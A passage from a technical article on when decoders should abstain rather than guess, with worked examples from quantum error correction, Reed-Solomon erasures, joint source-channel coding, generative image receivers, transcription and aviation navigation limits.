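| 0.90 | 3.30% | 99.69% | 11 |
| 0.95 | 6.19% | 99.81% | 4 |

(The first row comes from a separate test at a physical error rate of 0.1%, apparently the same noise level. The abstract gives 99.21% as the accuracy of the network alone, but that figure already includes some help from the matching decoder.)

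Chow's rule applies directly to the last column, which is calculated from the other two. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 is worthwhile only if preventing one error is worth more than about 24 uses of the slow decoder. The column also suggests that the network's confidence is fairly well calibrated at this noise level. Answers with confidence between 0.80 and 0.90 should be wrong 10 to 20% of the time, and passing them to the slow decoder removed 11 errors per hundred.

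It's less clear whether the arrangement is fast enough. The network took 154 microseconds to decode a single run, but only about 2 microseconds per run in batches of 512. A superconducting quantum computer completes a round of checks in roughly a microsecond, so seven rounds take about 7 microseconds, and a machine that needs each answer promptly can't wait to collect 512 runs. Chongder didn't time the matching decoder separately, so the delay for the difficult runs is unknown.

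Heavier noise makes a fixed threshold unreliable. At a physical error rate of 0.5%, the network was right in only 76.7% of runs, but its average confidence was still 94.7%. (Elsewhere Chongder lists the network's accuracy at the same distance and noise level as 99.7%. One of the two figures is probably mislabelled, and the higher one may belong to the matching decoder.) The matching decoder always answers, so the pair still has forced output. An application that needs protection from hopeless runs would have to add a second threshold after the matching decoder.

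### Substituting a default estimate

When the message is a number, the receiver can replace a missing value with an estimate. Liu and colleagues split the mean-squared error D, the average squared difference between the true value and the output, over the three outcomes:

$$D = P_{\text{right}}\,M_{\text{right}} + P_{\text{silent}}\,M_{\text{fallback}} + P_{\text{wrong}}\,M_{\text{wrong}}.$$

Each P is the probability of an outcome, and each M is the mean-squared error given that outcome. After an abstention, M is the error of the fallback estimate. Replacing undetected errors with abstentions therefore helps if the fallback is closer to the truth than a wrong message.

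Take a weather station where the temperature averages 15 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C. A correctly decoded reading has a mean-squared error of 0.1. Using the average as the fallback gives an error of 25, the variance. If a wrong message contains a typical temperature from some other day, its error is 50. If it can contain any value from −35 to 65 °C with equal probability, its error is 858. With the outcome rates from the earlier comparison, the totals are:

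| Wrong messages contain | Fallback | Forced decoder | Abstaining decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| a typical temperature | long-run average | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| a typical temperature | previous reading (error 4) | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| any value in the range | long-run average | 85.9 | 21.7 |

The forced decoder does slightly better in the first row because the penalty for an error is only about twice the penalty for a silence, below the threshold of 2.25. A better fallback reverses the result without changing the decoder. Liu and colleagues suggest computing a rough estimate directly from the received signal when the full decoder reports a failure, since the signal may still contain some information about the value.

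They also recommend clipping, which means limiting outputs to a plausible range. If the weather station moves every reading outside 5 to 25 °C to the nearer limit, the forced decoder's error in the last row falls from 85.9 to about 11.5. Clipping makes wrong messages less harmful but doesn't reveal them, and it slightly distorts genuine readings on very hot or cold days.

For safety, the average error may matter less than the chance of a single dangerous output. If right answers and fallback estimates are both safe, only undetected errors can be dangerous. To keep the chance of any dangerous output in a batch of 1,000 below 0.1%, the undetected error rate has to be at most one in a million. Liu and colleagues show that a 20-bit random hash can achieve this rate against random faults in the receiver's own memory, if the hash is kept in protected memory. The hash can't detect a message that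 was already wrong when the receiver computed it.

A compact disc player's error-correcting code can repair a damaged stretch of about 4,000 bits, or 2.5 mm of track. For longer stretches, up to about 12,000 bits, the player can estimate missing sound samples by interpolating between their neighbours. This only works if the decoder marks the samples it couldn't repair.

### Marking gaps for a later decoder

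Marked gaps also help when another error-correcting code processes the output. A code with minimum distance d can correct e errors and fill f gaps (erasures) whenever

$$2e + f < d.$$

If the decoder ignores the f missing positions, any two codewords still differ in at least d − f of the remaining ones, so the nearest codeword is the right one as long as e is less than half of d − f. Each additional error therefore reduces the number of gaps the code can tolerate by two.

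For example, a common Reed-Solomon code, which works on bytes instead of bits, puts 223 message bytes into a block of 255 and has d = 33. Suppose an earlier decoder supplies the bytes and noise has destroyed 20 of them. If that decoder guesses them, nearly all will be wrong, and 2 × 20 = 40 exceeds the margin of 32. If it marks them as gaps instead, the Reed-Solomon decoder can fill them all and still correct six errors elsewhere.

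An error here uses as much margin as two gaps, so by Chow's rule the earlier decoder should still guess, rather than mark a gap, whenever its guess is more likely right than wrong. Per hundred symbols, the forced decoder in the comparison uses 20 units of margin on average, while the abstaining decoder uses 22 (18 for gaps and 4 for errors). The abstaining decoder's threshold is therefore slightly too strict for this purpose.

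In 1966 Forney found a way to avoid fixing the threshold in advance. The earlier decoder passes on its best guess for each symbol and the number of bits it changed to get there. The later decoder treats the symbols with the most changes as missing, tries several cutoffs, and keeps the result closest to the received string. This doubles the number of flipped bits that the two codes together are guaranteed to correct, compared with passing on guesses alone.

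### When a degraded answer is better

Forced output makes the most sense when a partly wrong answer is still useful and the input can't be repeated. People on a live video call, for example, would usually rather see a blurred face than a frozen screen. Forced output makes even more sense if a later stage can weigh uncertain evidence.

Suppose three cameras read the same character, which can only be an 8 or a B, and each assigns an 80% probability to 8. With a confidence threshold of 90%, all three would abstain. But if their errors are independent and both characters are equally common, the combined odds are 4³ to 1 in favor of 8, a probability of 98.5%. Abstaining would discard this evidence, so each camera should pass on its reading, along with the probability so that the uncertainty isn't hidden.

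Communication networks usually deliver a packet only if it is free of errors, as Khosravirad (2025) points out in *Rateless Joint Source-Channel Coding, and a Blueprint for 6G Semantic Communications*. If each bit independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong after decoding, 63% of 10,000-bit packets contain an error. The network discards all of these packets, although almost every bit in them is right. Delivering them would help only if the application can tolerate errors, because a single wrong bit in an ordinary compressed file can spoil much of what follows.

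### Sudden failure and gradual decline

Most systems use separate source and channel coding, in which one program compresses a picture into bits and an error-correcting code then protects them. Joint source-channel coding instead maps the picture directly to the transmitted signal, so that small amounts of noise in the signal cause small changes in the decoded picture.

The simplest joint scheme sends each value as a signal of proportional strength. Liu and colleagues note that this is optimal for Gaussian values and Gaussian noise with one transmission per value. At a signal-to-noise ratio of S, its mean-squared error is 1/(1 + S) times the variance of the values. The table compares it with an ideal separate code designed for 10 dB, which stops working at any weaker signal. Errors are multiples of the variance:

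| Signal-to-noise ratio | Joint scheme | Separate code, average value on failure | Separate code, forced output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.91 |
| 5 dB | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.91 |
| 10 dB | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 20 dB | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Engineers call the sudden failure below 10 dB the cliff effect. Above 10 dB, the separate code's error stays at 0.09 because the compression has already set the quality, which is called the levelling-off effect. The joint scheme has neither problem. Below the cliff, the separate code has a lower error when it abstains and uses the average than when it returns a wrong message, but the joint scheme's error is lower than either.

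Pictures don't have such a simple optimal mapping, so researchers train neural networks to find a good one. Khosravirad points out that this is difficult in practice because the application doesn't know the current state of the channel, and the network operator, who does, shouldn't see the picture. In his design, the application always produces a long string of bits with the most important information first. The operator cuts off the end to fit the channel and keeps the share of flipped bits steady. The receiver's neural network produces a picture from whatever part arrives, so a weaker channel gives a poorer picture instead of none.

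Maric agrees that learned joint coding removes the cliff, but warns that it may perform poorly when the content or the channel differs substantially from the training data. The architecture alone doesn't guarantee a gradual decline, so this needs testing in a corruption sweep. Maric also cautions against ranking the published systems, because their evaluations used different data, channels and measures.

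Gradual decline is also less useful for words than for pictures. In *Dense auto-hetero associative memories applied to noisy communication channels*, Agliari, Alessandrelli and colleagues (2026) propose a system that represents each word by a mixture of three stored patterns. The receiver's network separates the mixture, combines the three patterns into a code, and returns the word with the nearest code. They say that performance declines gradually under strong corruption, where conventional secure transmission fails abruptly. But the receiver always returns a word, so as performance declines, more of the intact-looking words are wrong.

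This receiver could abstain whenever the nearest code is farther away than a set limit. With 400 stored patterns, there are about 10.6 million possible triplets, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words would use only 0.5% of them. Most wrong triplets would therefore belong to no word, and their codes would be far from every code in the vocabulary.

### Sharp pictures of something else

Generative receivers weaken the case for forced output in images, because the damage may no longer be visible. In *JSCGC*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual decoder with a large image generator. The received signal steers the generator as it turns random noise into a picture in 50 steps. They trained the sender and the generator together to preserve information about the source while keeping the output realistic.

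The system scored better than conventional and earlier generative receivers on most measures of realism and content similarity, especially with weak signals. At −5 dB, it scored about three times as high as the strongest competitor on DINO, which measures how similar two pictures are in content. But it was less accurate pixel by pixel than receivers designed for reconstruction. As the signal weakened, the other systems' pictures became blurred or developed artificial textures, while this system's pictures stayed realistic but matched the source less closely.

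By a rough calculation, very little of such a picture can come from the source. In the main tests, a picture of 512 × 768 pixels takes 3,072 transmitted symbols by the usual definition of the bandwidth ratio. At −5 dB, those symbols can carry at most about 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes. That might be enough to convey the scene and the approximate positions of its objects, but the generator has to supply almost all the fine detail.

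The grid-like artefacts that Wu and colleagues regard as a defect in one competing receiver are a defect in entertainment video, but in a security camera's recording they let the viewer see that the details are unreliable. The viewer has no such sign when a generator invents a sharp number plate. Maric also lists unsupported details among the risks of generative systems.

One remedy would be to generate several pictures from the same signal and blur the regions where they differ, since the signal probably doesn't determine those regions. This wouldn't catch details that the generator always fills in the same way, as the transcriber did when it always wrote "at nine". It would also be slow, because a single picture took 21.6 seconds with 50 steps, or 8.6 seconds with 20 steps and slightly lower quality.

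### Live captions and medical transcription

Live captioning software can't wait for speech to be repeated, and a viewer who hears some of the sound can often correct a wrong word. If an error is twice as harmful as a gap, the software should show any word that is more likely right than wrong. For a phone number in an emergency announcement, an error might be 20 times as harmful as a gap, so the software should show the number only if the chance of error is below 5%. If the chance is higher, it could delay the caption by a second or two to use more of the sentence, and mark a gap if that doesn't help. During music or applause, it should show no words, because leaving them out does no harm.

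In medical transcription, someone can replay the recording if the software keeps it. Suppose a replay takes a clinician 20 seconds, and a wrong dose in the record does as much harm as losing 20 hours of work. Chow's limit is then 1 in 3,600, or 0.03%. Showing statistically that the error rate is below that limit would take nearly 11,000 accepted doses without an error. Until then, the software should ask the clinician to confirm every dose. For a filler word, an error may do less harm than the time lost to a replay, so the software should print its best guess.

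A single threshold for the whole transcript would be too loose for doses or too strict for everything else. If the software flags too many words, say one in ten, clinicians may start approving passages without listening, so abstention no longer leads to a real check.

### Provenance lookup

A failed watermark lookup usually does little harm, since the user sees no record, as with most pictures, which have no watermark. Attributing a picture to the wrong source is much worse, but a decoder does not need to be very cautious to avoid it, because a false identifier almost never matches a registered one, as the TrustMark example showed.

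The decoder can therefore guess with little risk of a false match. If it tries 1,000 candidate identifiers for each of a billion unmarked pictures, and the candidates are effectively random, the expected number of false matches in a registry of a million entries is only about 0.4. The main drawback is that this takes a trillion database queries. A platform that labels a picture as watermarked before consulting the registry doesn't have this protection and needs a strict decoder. In either case, the platform should compare the picture with the registered original to catch copied watermarks.

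### Quantum state preparation

Discarding a state during preparation wastes little work because the quantum computer hasn't used it yet. If the decoder rejects 10% of attempts, each accepted state takes 1.11 attempts on average. Post-selection can reduce errors so much that a strict threshold is usually worth the extra attempts. The machine can also prepare states ahead of time so that a rejection doesn't delay the computation.

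Abstaining in the middle of a computation means losing all the work so far. If a computation has 1,000 steps and the decoder aborts at each one with a probability of 0.1%, it takes 2.7 attempts on average to finish. At 1% per step, it takes about 23,000. The same decoder should therefore use a strict threshold during preparation and a very loose one, or none, later. When the decoder is unsure mid-computation, a slower decoder is a better fallback than a restart, if it can finish in time.

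### Satellite navigation for aircraft

Aviation authorities don't set a single price for silence and error. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) limits each separately in Annex 10 to the Chicago Convention. For satellite guidance on a Category I approach, which can bring an aircraft down to about 60 metres before the pilot has to see the runway, the main limits are:

| Event | Highest permitted probability |
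|---|---|
| No service when the approach should begin | between 1% and 0.001%, depending on the airport's needs |
| Service stops during the approach | 8 in a million per 15 seconds |
| Misleading position without a timely warning | 2 in 10 million per approach |

For an approach lasting 150 seconds, the limit on interruptions is about 1 in 12,500, which is 400 times the limit on misleading positions. ICAO requires a designer to meet both limits, so this ratio isn't a fixed exchange rate between interruptions and errors, as in Chow's rule. A fixed rate would let the designer accept any number of interruptions if they prevented enough errors. If no threshold satisfies both limits, the designer needs better signals or equipment, just as the engineer with the 31-bit code needed another code.

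In satellite navigation, a small position error counts as a right answer. The receiver uses the satellites' positions and a model of their errors to calculate a protection level, a distance that its position error should almost never exceed. It abstains if the protection level is greater than the alert limit, which is 40 metres horizontally for a Category I approach. If the true error exceeds the alert limit, the system has six seconds to warn the crew.

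The consequences of silence also depend on when it occurs. Before the approach, the crew can switch to another procedure or airport. During the approach, they may have to break off, climb away and try again, which is safe but adds work and uses fuel. ICAO therefore tolerates a missing service far more readily before an approach than during one.
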